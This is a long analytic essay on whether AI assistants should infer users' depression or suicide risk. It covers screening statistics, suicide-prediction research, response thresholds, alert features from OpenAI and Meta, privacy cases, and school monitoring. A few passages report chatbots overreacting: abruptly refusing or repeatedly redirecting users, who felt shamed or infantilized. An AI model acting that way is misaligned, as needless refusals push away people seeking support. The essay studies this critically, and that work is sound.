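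The language model that screened sessions in the Ash audit had the easier task of recognizing suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user had expressed. Stamatis and colleagues compared its flags with clinicians' judgments of 600 randomly chosen sessions and found that 6 of its 11 flags were right. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. It found all six real cases, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%.

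Its specificity was 99.2%, far higher than that of the other two. But if only one session in a thousand contained such content, as might be the case for a general assistant, about 11% of its flags would be right.

The audit also shows how much the threshold matters. Clinicians confirmed 16% of the sessions they reviewed in September and 51% in December, after the threshold for a review had risen from one flag in four readings to three flags in four, though the two months may have differed in other ways. All three sessions in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources had at least three flags, so they would still have been reviewed under the stricter rule.

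### Checking the same people every week

An assistant that follows people for months has to check them repeatedly, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. With a specificity of 95%, weekly checks on a million people would produce about 50,000 false alarms each week. If the errors were independent from week to week, 93% of the people who stayed well would trigger at least one false alarm within a year.

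A control chart is much stricter. At the traditional setting of one false alarm per 370 checks, checking a million stable people weekly would produce about 2,700 false alarms a week, or 140,000 a year. About 13% of the people would have at least one false alarm over the year.

Suppose 1% of users begin to deteriorate during the year and the chart detects 80% of them. It would then raise about 150 correct alarms a week along with the 2,700 false ones, so about 5% of alarms would be correct. Allowing only one false alarm per 3,700 checks would cut false alarms to 270 a week. More than a third of alarms would then be correct, if the chart still detected as many people. The alarms would come later, but perhaps by only a few checks, as in Smit and colleagues' simulation.

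Repeating the check can also improve precision. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flags someone, the odds that they are deteriorating rise from 16:99 to 256:99, a probability of 72%. But only 64% of the people who are deteriorating would set off both checks.

Independent checks are hard to get, though. If a user's night job causes a false alarm on Monday, it will probably cause another on Thursday. Asking the user how they are is a better second check because the answer contains new information.

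### The record of suicide prediction

Researchers have spent decades trying to predict suicide, which is much rarer than depression. Their results are relevant to an assistant, but predicting a death, predicting an attempt and recognizing suicidal thoughts that someone has expressed are different tasks.

Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) review the older evidence in *Suicide risk assessment*. Franklin and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 365 long-term studies found that single risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths barely better than chance. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies that combined several factors to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44% had not been in the high-risk group. Clinicians' predictions of self-harm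 after a hospital stay were little better than chance.

Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records, mostly from health services and insurers. The table shows its results for studies that followed groups of patients over time. Hospital-treated self-harm is a broader category than suicide attempts.

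| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of patients with the outcome | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |

The models were about equally accurate for both outcomes, so precision differs almost entirely because deaths are rarer. Spittal and colleagues also calculated precision in other groups for a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is close to the pooled results. It would be 66% for self-harm within a year among people who had just left the hospital after harming themselves. It would be 0.1%, or one correct alarm in a thousand, for suicide in the general population.

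These figures may be too favorable, since only 3 of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. For suicide attempts, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for self-injury without suicidal intent. But even with a high AUC, precision can be very low when the outcome is rare.

Precision falls further when the forecast covers a shorter period. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a model that flagged the 5% of patients at highest risk. Of these patients, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days and 0.19% within a week. Teismann and colleagues estimate that, for recently discharged psychiatric patients, a typical risk assessment produces 77 false alarms per correct one over a year and about 4,600 over a day.

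Part of this fall comes from how researchers count false alarms. If someone dies three months after an alarm, researchers forecasting one week ahead count it as false, even though it identified a person who needed help. A short window is the right test for an alarm that triggers an emergency response, but it is too strict for one that leads to an offer of treatment lasting months.

Recognizing suicidal thoughts is more feasible because a reader can check the answer against the text, but these thoughts are a poor predictor of death. Teismann and colleagues describe a calculation based on more than 80,000 people who filled in the PHQ-9. Of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, about 0.3% died by suicide within four years, ten times the rate among people who reported none. If a system recognized every such person and treated each alarm as a prediction of suicide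 within four years, about 99.7% of its alarms would be wrong.

An alarm would also miss many people. Between 50% and 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior do not tell anyone, and 11% to 17% of people in studies of suicide attempts report no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

### Whether low precision matters

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should receive treatment. The models classified more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died as low risk, and a service that relied on this classification might give them less care. Spittal and colleagues would instead offer a needs assessment and effective follow-up care to everyone a hospital treats for self-harm.

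Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging models by precision alone, arguing that low precision may be acceptable if the response does no harm and has other benefits. They cite an economic model of American primary care in which a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were worth their cost if at least 0.07% of alarms correctly predicted a suicide, or 0.8% a suicide attempt. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 0.2% and 1.7%.

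By that standard, the 6% precision for deaths in the meta-analysis is more than enough. Even the 0.1% for the general population would be just enough to justify the calls, though not the therapy. The comparison is rough because the populations and time periods differ, but it shows that a very low precision can be good enough for a cheap response.

The two sides also disagree about how good the models are. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new data, and identified five that performed well in those tests. They consider blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based", but Fazel, an author of the review, helped develop one of the five.

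Their standard of success includes calibration, meaning that about 5% of the people a model gives a 5% risk should have the outcome. The two of the five models that predict death after a medical visit overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for the patients they ranked highest, who are the patients a system would raise alarms about.

Much of the dispute disappears once the two questions are separated, because a model can rank patients well and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm.

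### When a suspicion justifies acting

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an action is warranted, c the cost of a needless action and b the benefit of a warranted one. Acting gains p × b on average and loses (1 − p) × c, so it is better than doing nothing when:

p > c / (c + b)

Suppose a needless gentle question, such as "You've mentioned being tired a lot, how are you doing?", does one unit of harm by annoying the person, and a warranted one brings 50 units of benefit. The threshold, meaning the probability of being right above which asking is worthwhile, is 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose also that a needless call to emergency services does 500 units of harm, because police at the door can frighten someone and destroy their trust, and a warranted call brings 1,000 units of benefit. The threshold is then 500/1,500, or 33%. These values are invented, and people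 will disagree about them, but any reasonable choice would put the threshold for calling emergency services far above the one for asking a question.

If 1% of users are deteriorating, a user flagged by the detector from the first example has a 14% chance of being one of them, which is high enough to justify asking the question. If only 0.1% are deteriorating, the chance is 1.6%, which is slightly too low to justify even the question.

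Both figures are far too low to justify an emergency call. The actual gap is even wider, because p for an emergency call is the probability that someone is in immediate danger, and most people who are deteriorating are not. No statistical forecast of suicide in the coming hours approaches 33%. A user's statement that they are about to attempt suicide is a different kind of evidence.

A detector is useful only if its result changes what the assistant should do. At a prevalence of 5%, users flagged by the ChatGPT-history classifier would have a 7% chance of having symptoms, and unflagged users would have a 4% chance. Both are above 2%, so the assistant might as well ask everyone. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) formalized this for doctors with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing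 above the upper one, and test only in between.

The stronger detector would pass this test at a prevalence of 1%, because only 0.2% of the users it didn't flag would be true cases. But if the harm of a needless question were less than 1/470 of the benefit of a warranted one, asking everyone would again be better. The case for monitoring people to decide who should receive a response is therefore weaker when the response is milder.

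The rule also depends on b being positive, because no level of precision can justify a response that makes people worse. Even well-intentioned responses can do harm. In a trial with adult outpatients who often thought about suicide, those offered brief training in coping skills harmed themselves more often than those who received usual care.

The value of c also varies. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* describes alert fatigue among clinicians, and Sehgal and colleagues warn that users may dismiss prompts that appear too often. With weekly checks, a specificity of 95% would produce a needless question every 20 weeks on average, while a chart set to one false alarm per 370 checks would produce one about every seven years. A user might forgive needless questions far more easily at the second rate.

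Teismann and colleagues prefer to respond to how severe someone's suicidal thoughts already are rather than forecast suicide, much as doctors act on chest pain without calculating who will die. This approach suits an assistant that receives an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, because the danger is plausible and serious even if nobody can estimate its probability. But Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that most severely suicidal patients will not die soon, so drastic measures such as involuntary hospitalization would still harm many people who did not need them.

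## What an assistant can do with a suspicion

An assistant that suspects a user is getting worse can ask how they are and use the answer as further evidence. In the earlier example, where 1% of users were deteriorating, a flagged user had a 14% chance of being one of them. Suppose the assistant asks every flagged user how things have been, and 60% of those who are deteriorating say they are doing badly, compared with 10% of the others (both figures are invented). The chance rises to 49% for a user who says they are doing badly. It falls to 7% for a user who says "fine", which is still well above the 1% among all users. An assistant should therefore accept "fine" politely but keep some of its suspicion.

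*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* offers some evidence that asking directly works better than guessing. Software estimated how much adults needed support from their written answers. Adding an explicit question about suicidality improved the estimates significantly, because the other answers contained little information about it. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, since the therapists whose ratings served as the standard had judged each person's suicidality immediately before judging their need for support.

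### From a change of tone to an emergency call

The possible responses differ in how far they intrude on the user.

| Response | What it involves | Main cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | A warmer or slower reply | Almost none |
| Mentioning the pattern | Connecting the user's old messages | The user may feel watched |
| Direct question | Asking about mood or suicidal thoughts | Annoyance or embarrassment |
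| Questionnaire | A few minutes of questions about symptoms | Wasted time, perhaps needless worry |
| Suggesting a person or service | Advice to seek help elsewhere | The user may feel dismissed |
| Alerting someone | A friend or parent learns of the concern | Fright, conflict and lost trust |
| Human review and emergency services | Strangers read the chat, and police may come | Lost privacy, fear and possibly danger |

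The threshold rule requires stronger evidence for responses with greater downsides. An assistant doesn't have to try the responses in order, because a statement that someone is about to attempt suicide justifies skipping the early ones.

The writer of the six invented messages asked at four in the morning for a note canceling Saturday with a sister. The assistant could write the note and add one of the following:

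- *Change of tone.* "It's late, so I kept this short. I also said you'd like to see her another time, but take that out if it isn't true."
- *Mentioning the pattern.* "You've been writing in the early hours lately, and last month you were tired even after nine hours' sleep. It may just be your schedule, but how have things been?"
- *Direct question.* "You used to make plans with people, and now you're canceling them. How have you been feeling these past few weeks?"

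Each version describes something the user can check, without naming an illness. If the user's answer to the last question sounded hopeless, the assistant could ask, "Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" The second and third versions require a memory of ordinary messages, which ChatGPT's safety summaries are not designed to provide.

Small differences in wording may greatly affect what a person discloses. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* analyzed how clinicians in an emergency department asked patients about self-harm. More than half of their questions invited a "no", as in "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases when the question invited a "no" and in 65% when it invited a "yes". Wording may not explain the whole gap, because clinicians might have used questions that invited a "yes"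 mainly with patients who had already hinted at self-harm. Still, an assistant that offers an innocent explanation should end with an open question, because "It's just your schedule, right?" makes it easy to agree and move on.

### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Studies have repeatedly failed to find that asking someone about suicide puts the idea into their head, as many people fear. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies comparing people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behavior, self-harm or distress. They want more high-quality trials before anyone considers the question settled.

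Some results even suggest a benefit from raising the subject of suicide. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* mentions a meta-analysis in which exposure to suicide-related content slightly reduced suicidal thoughts. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomized trial of school screening in which students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards. Among high-risk students, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those who did not.

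This evidence comes from research and clinical settings, where people expect personal questions. It doesn't cover an assistant that brings up suicide during an unrelated task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, or one that asks every week. But it suggests that asking once, plainly, is unlikely to cause serious harm, so fear of planting the idea is a poor reason for an assistant to stay silent.

A questionnaire is more intrusive, but its score can be compared with later ones, so it could help give an assistant the baseline it otherwise lacks. People who use mental health apps seem open to this. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, some interviewees suggested regular check-ins to detect deterioration, and others wanted an app to explain that feeling low after a session can be normal.

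Telling people their depression screening results could conceivably make them worse. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* tested this in a randomized trial that gave people standard feedback, tailored feedback or none. After one month, depression had worsened in 5.7% of those given standard feedback, 2.0% of those given tailored feedback and 2.9% of those given none. After six months, the figures were 4.1%, 5.1% and 6.8%. None of the differences from the group without feedback was significant, and the standard feedback group went from the highest rate at one month to the lowest at six, so its higher early rate was probably due to chance. But so few people got worse that the trial could not rule out a real short-term increase.

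### Suggesting help to someone who refuses it

Chatbots almost always refer people who disclose suicidal thoughts to outside help, but their responses vary greatly when the person declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

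In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply included a referral. After that, the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

Persistence is not necessarily good, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Chatbots that gave up sooner presented themselves more often as the user's source of support, which could discourage someone from seeking human help. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models without the extra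 instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add.

The clearest failing, common to all the chatbots, was urging users to get help without asking what was stopping them. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help included that question. Volunteers who learn to help suicidal people practice asking it, because a person who fears the police needs a different suggestion from one who can't afford a therapist. Many users have already considered such obstacles. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, often because they had no access to a professional or feared burdening others. The paper argues that an assistant should prepare such people to contact another person. An assistant could ask, "What makes calling someone hard right now?" and then offer to help draft a text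 to a friend.

### When therapists receive a warning

Psychotherapy provides the best evidence on whether warnings about deterioration help. In the more advanced systems, patients regularly fill in a questionnaire, and software compares their scores with the usual course of earlier patients. If someone is doing much worse than expected, the software warns the therapist that the patient is "not on track". This method measures progress mainly against other people, unlike a control chart.

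Therapists seem to need help predicting which patients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists predicted that 3 of their 550 patients would deteriorate, but 40 did.

The benefit is real but small. In the largest meta-analysis reviewed, with 58 studies and 21,699 patients, feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. If outcomes follow bell curves, a random patient treated with feedback would do better than a random patient treated without it 54% of the time, where 50% means no effect.

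| Patients | Effect of feedback in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All patients, largest meta-analysis | 0.15 |
| Patients not on track, largest meta-analysis | 0.17 |
| Patients not on track, range across meta-analyses | 0.17–0.53 |
| Patients not on track, when therapists also received tools for dealing with the problem | 0.35–0.49 |

The highest figure, 0.53, comes from only six studies. Many trials also measured success with the same questionnaire they used for feedback. Patients may have learned to answer it more favorably, so even the small average effect could be an overestimate.

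Feedback works best for people with common, milder problems. Studies of inpatients with personality disorders and of people with severe mood disorders found no benefit and sometimes possible harm. Some recent studies report that warnings without advice on what to do next can also be demoralizing. In one trial, a third of clinicians never opened a report.

An assistant's warning would be at a disadvantage because it would rely on an estimate from text and might not reach anyone with clinical training. A banner that only tells users they seem worse would resemble the warnings without advice. If a user already has a therapist, offering to help summarize the past few weeks for the next appointment seems more promising, though the trials didn't test it.

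### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began to offer a way to alert someone close to an adult user in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works as follows:

1. A user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) with a personal account names one adult in the settings. That person has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
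3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
4. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

The message tells the contact that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in. It includes no quotations or details from the chat. The launch announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, while the help page mentions only suicide. The trigger may be narrower than announced, or the help page may just use simpler wording.

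OpenAI's guide *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide, listen, avoid guilt and agree on a time to talk again. One of its suggested openings is "You have not seemed like yourself lately", which states an observation without a diagnosis.

The design protects privacy fairly well, since the user chooses the contact and knows before anyone reads the chat. But an hour is too long when someone is in immediate danger, and OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service. A slow depression without talk of suicide would not trigger it.

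People may also not know the feature exists. A reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) checked with her editor and several other users, and none had ever received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't receive one either. When she asked ChatGPT by voice, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It also seems to have published nothing on how many alerts were right or whether they helped.

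Experts NPR interviewed saw some promise in the feature. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, people who live with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, partly because they believe they are a burden. The feature may miss people like Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. Offering it to every new user, much as doctors ask patients for an emergency contact, would at least make signing up less of an admission.

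### Alerts to parents and emergency services

For teenagers, companies alert a parent instead of a contact the user has chosen. ChatGPT's parental controls are meant to notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, but no alert arrived when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the new teenage version.

In July, Meta announced similar alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). A dedicated AI system looks for chats with Meta AI that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews each chat before an alert goes out. Meta had already sent alerts about repeated Instagram searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. In October it extended these search alerts to Facebook (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm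 content*, 2026).

When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. This policy is reasonable if an unnecessary alert leads to a kind conversation. It is riskier for a teenager whose distress comes from conflict at home, or who was using the chatbot to work out how to tell a parent something.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide last year. The announcement has no data on how many of these people were in danger or what happened when help arrived, so the number shows only how often Meta made referrals.

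### Overreaction and sudden endings

Some users experience even mild responses as rejection. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them, for *Beyond the Single Turn*. One user felt shame when a chatbot called a topic inappropriate. She was also wary of the 988 crisis line, which had once checked her location, because a needless call can lead to a police visit. Another user felt "infantilized" when he mentioned how alcohol affected him as he aged and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. One professional warned that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

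Not everyone thought the refusals were harmful. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated examples of them at 3.6 on average and professionals at 4.1, both close to the middle. One man who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, which may explain why the advice was useful to him. The examples came mostly from online complaints, so they probably make refusals look worse than they usually are.

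Overreaction could also teach people to hide their distress. The woman who had felt shame still preferred blunt refusals to subtle ones, because they showed her that something she had written had triggered the system. A person who learns which words trigger it can avoid them, and would then get less help and be harder to monitor. Tang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the risk is a strong reason to begin with responses that users don't experience as punishment.

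*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a chatbot can do psychological harm by switching without warning from a warm conversation to a scripted refusal. Morrin supports a similar view with evidence from human care. Psychotherapy that ends early or against the patient's wishes is associated with worse outcomes, while repairing a strained relationship is associated with better ones. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the conversation, and a lost connection can interrupt that improvement.

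The evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Some patients leave therapy because they are getting worse, so the ending may not have caused the harm. Patients also often choose to leave, while a refusal is imposed on the user. A refused user can open a new chat within seconds, so the break is less final than a lost call. But a refusal may do more harm to someone who turned to a chatbot because they had no one else. Morrin accepts that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful, and suggests supervised experiments comparing different ways of disengaging.

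An assistant can refuse a dangerous request without ending the conversation. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the system to acknowledge their feelings when it refused, and to blame its own limits instead of the user. An assistant could reply, "I can't help with that because I don't want you to get hurt, but I'd like to keep talking. What happened today?"

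## Privacy and the risks of inferring mental states

A user who tells an assistant "I've been depressed since March" has chosen to disclose their depression. If software infers the same thing from canceled dinners and messages at four in the morning, it creates health information that the user never gave. The user may not know this information exists, and so may be unable to correct it if it is wrong. If the company stores the inference, it may stay on record after the depression has ended and the messages have been deleted.

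People can choose not to mention their mental state, but they can hardly prevent software from inferring it, because they don't know which facts the software will use. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) discusses a phone that its owner often leaves uncharged. Software might treat the low battery as a sign of depression, although the owner may have just switched the phone off.

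### Leaks, lawsuits and advertising

Stored health information can leak. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, tried to extort money from thousands of its patients. Inferred mental health scores would be even easier to exploit, because a thief could sort a million users by severity without reading their conversations.

Courts can also demand data for reasons unrelated to the users. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, a duty that lasted until September. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer would want a year of the other parent's weekly depression scores, whether or not they were accurate.

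Insurers and advertisers also have uses for such data. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), who had spent eight years on the charity's board, recalls that insurers really wanted its data and that many other groups wanted to buy the data outright. The board refused. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million to settle US government charges that it had shared customers' health data with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private.

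### Police visits and hospital stays

A mistaken alarm does the most damage when it brings the police. Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* describes the death of John Albers, a high school student, in January 2018. Someone called emergency services because Albers had reportedly threatened suicide in a video chat. An officer fired 13 shots into the family minivan as it came out of the garage, killing Albers. Police said the minivan had moved toward the officer, while a lawsuit by Albers's mother said he was only backing it out. No algorithm prompted the call, and one case can't show how often such visits go wrong.

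Police may also take someone to a hospital against their will. Marks argues that this could raise the risk of suicide, because the experience can be traumatic and suicide is more common shortly after people enter or leave a hospital. The timing is weak evidence that hospitalization causes harm, since hospitals admit people who are already in danger. Wrongly labeling someone as suicidal can also affect their later care. Marks gives the example of a doctor who withholds effective pain medication because an algorithm has classified the patient as suicidal.

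These errors may be more common for some groups than for others. Models that estimated depression from Facebook posts worked much worse for Black participants than for White ones. An assistant with the same weakness would help Black users less while reducing their privacy just as much.

### When the software contradicts the person

Slack and Barclay examine what happens when software infers depression and the person denies it. They fear an *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice against their group. In hermeneutical injustice, the concepts in general use don't fit a group's experience, or people with more power ignore the concepts that do. For instance, women had trouble explaining sexual harassment before the term existed.

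Their argument starts from existing psychiatric practice, in which clinicians often treat a patient's disagreement with a diagnosis as part of the illness. Supporters of digital phenotyping also describe its data as "objective" and patients' reports as subjective. A clinician who accepts both ideas will tend to believe the software over the patient, so the patient's objections no longer help catch its mistakes. A patient with a broken leg can explain why their phone has barely moved for a month, but the explanation helps only if somebody believes it. In psychiatry, a patient who isn't believed can be treated by force.

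People do hide their distress. At least half of those with suicidal thoughts or behavior tell nobody, so "I'm fine" is often untrue. Slack and Barclay don't claim that the patient is always right, and they leave open whose view should prevail. But "I'm fine" is still evidence, even if it is weak. In the earlier example, it lowered a flagged user's estimated chance of deteriorating from 14% to 7%. Leaving the estimate at 14% would ignore the user's answer, and raising it would treat denial as a symptom. Researchers could measure how much weight the answer deserves by checking how often people who say they are fine turn out to be well.

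The second form of injustice is relevant to what an assistant stores. A depression score alone omits context such as "I'm grieving" or "I'm looking after my father", so a fair record would keep the user's explanation with the score.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. Twitter users who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed posted a phrase from a list of possible signs of distress. The charity stored the flagged tweets and counted the flags for each person.

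Samaritans suspended the service after nine days. Nobody had notified the people whose tweets it scanned or asked for their consent, and bullies could sign up as easily as friends. Many people with mental health problems used Twitter for support, and critics warned that they would begin to censor themselves.

Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed, in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. The regulator thought it highly likely that some flagged tweets contained sensitive information about mental health. It pointed out that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the tweet it refers to, especially when the writer was never in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and the regulator questioned whether a system with such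 a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that Radar was unlikely to comply with the law.

Low precision can therefore be both a legal and a practical problem, at least when each alarm alerts an acquaintance that someone may be in trouble. The regulator knew of no complaints of actual damage, but probably few people knew that Radar had flagged them. Samaritans deleted the data and permanently closed the service in March 2015.

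### Facebook's suicide-detection program

In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to search for suicidal posts. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that the software considers the wording of a post, the comments under it, and the hour and day it was posted. A comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgency than "I'm here for you". Early versions flagged too many jokes about homework, so engineers trained the software on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Reviewers read the flagged posts and can show the person helpline numbers or, in serious cases, contact local authorities.

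In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017) reported that police or ambulance crews made more than 100 visits, which Facebook calls wellness checks, in a month. Marks puts the total at 3,500 or more by about a year later. According to Advisory Board (2019), some visits could end in a hospital screening against the user's will.

Facebook did not know how well its suicide-risk system worked. A spokeswoman told Marks that the company usually did not learn the outcome of a visit because first responders keep it confidential. The training data came from users' reports and reviewers' decisions, so the software may predict what worries a reviewer rather than who is in danger. Outsiders could not check either, because the company withheld details. One of its representatives told MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that those details might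 help people game the system. In the same report, Marks warns that fear of a police visit could stop people from talking openly.

Facebook excluded the EU from the program's 2017 expansion, and its lead EU regulator, in Ireland, "strongly cautioned" it about safeguards in a later proposal (GDPR.Report, 2020). In the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*, Instagram's European policy director explained that regulators could regard a reviewer's decision about whether to send someone help as a mental health assessment.

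Under the compromise, from November 2020, software in the EU and UK could hide a post about suicide or, if its confidence was high enough, delete it (Mosseri, 2020, *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*). It could not pass the post to a person who might offer help. In April 2022, after talks with the government and the regulator, the company lifted that restriction in the UK but not in the EU.

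### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteer counselors text with people in distress. Its board allowed the founder to start a company, Loris.ai, that would sell training based on what the counselors had learned. The charity kept a stake in Loris and gave it access to conversations with identifying details removed.

In January 2022, Politico reported that data Crisis Text Line had shared with Loris could be used to develop customer support software. According to Silicon Republic, Politico also found that Loris had promised the charity part of its revenue and that the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half. Within days, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that the sharing had ended, that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since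 the beginning of 2020. Trujillo (2025), writing for the charity, states that it made no money from the arrangement.

The scandal arose because people objected to the commercial use of crisis messages, although there was no known leak. EPIC, a US privacy group, argued that such use is unethical however thoroughly a company removes identifying details. The terms of service permitted it, but boyd knew that nobody in crisis would read them.

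boyd's account is most useful for showing how the uses multiplied. The charity first stored conversations so that one counselor could take over from another. It then used them to train counselors, to decide who needed an answer first when too many people wrote at once, to support outside research, and finally to help a company. Each step had a defensible reason, and texters gave separate consent to none of them. boyd voted for Loris in the hope that wider training would reduce the need for crisis lines, and would not do so again. An assistant's record of its users' moods could acquire new uses in the same way.

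### Software that scans students' writing

School monitoring software is the closest precedent for an assistant because it examines what people write while they are doing something else. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times investigation that found almost half of American schoolchildren are monitored for suicide or self-harm risk on their school devices. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle, one of the largest providers, covers more than 5.8 million students.

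In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online for schools. Twelve reported monitoring students around the clock, but only six reported having a team of people who check the software's flags. Two offered to have their own staff respond to crises, and those staff could call the police at their discretion. Students whose only computer comes from the school are monitored more heavily than classmates who have their own.

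The best recent figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis (Fortune, 2025). A precision of about one-third is far better than Radar's reported 4%. But some alerts concerned matters other than suicide, such as suspected nudity in photography students' work, so the figure doesn't show how often suicide warnings were right.

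Most of the evidence of benefit comes from the companies. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* credits the company with helping to save 1,088 students' lives in a school year when it made 26,855 emergency calls. A rough check makes that number hard to believe. About 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, and younger children die by suicide far less often. Even at the teenagers' rate, about 580 of Gaggle's 5.8 million students would die by suicide in a year. If Gaggle had prevented another 1,088 suicides, its students would otherwise have been dying at almost three times that rate. The total may include other dangers, such as violence, but Gaggle would still need to know what would have happened without its calls.

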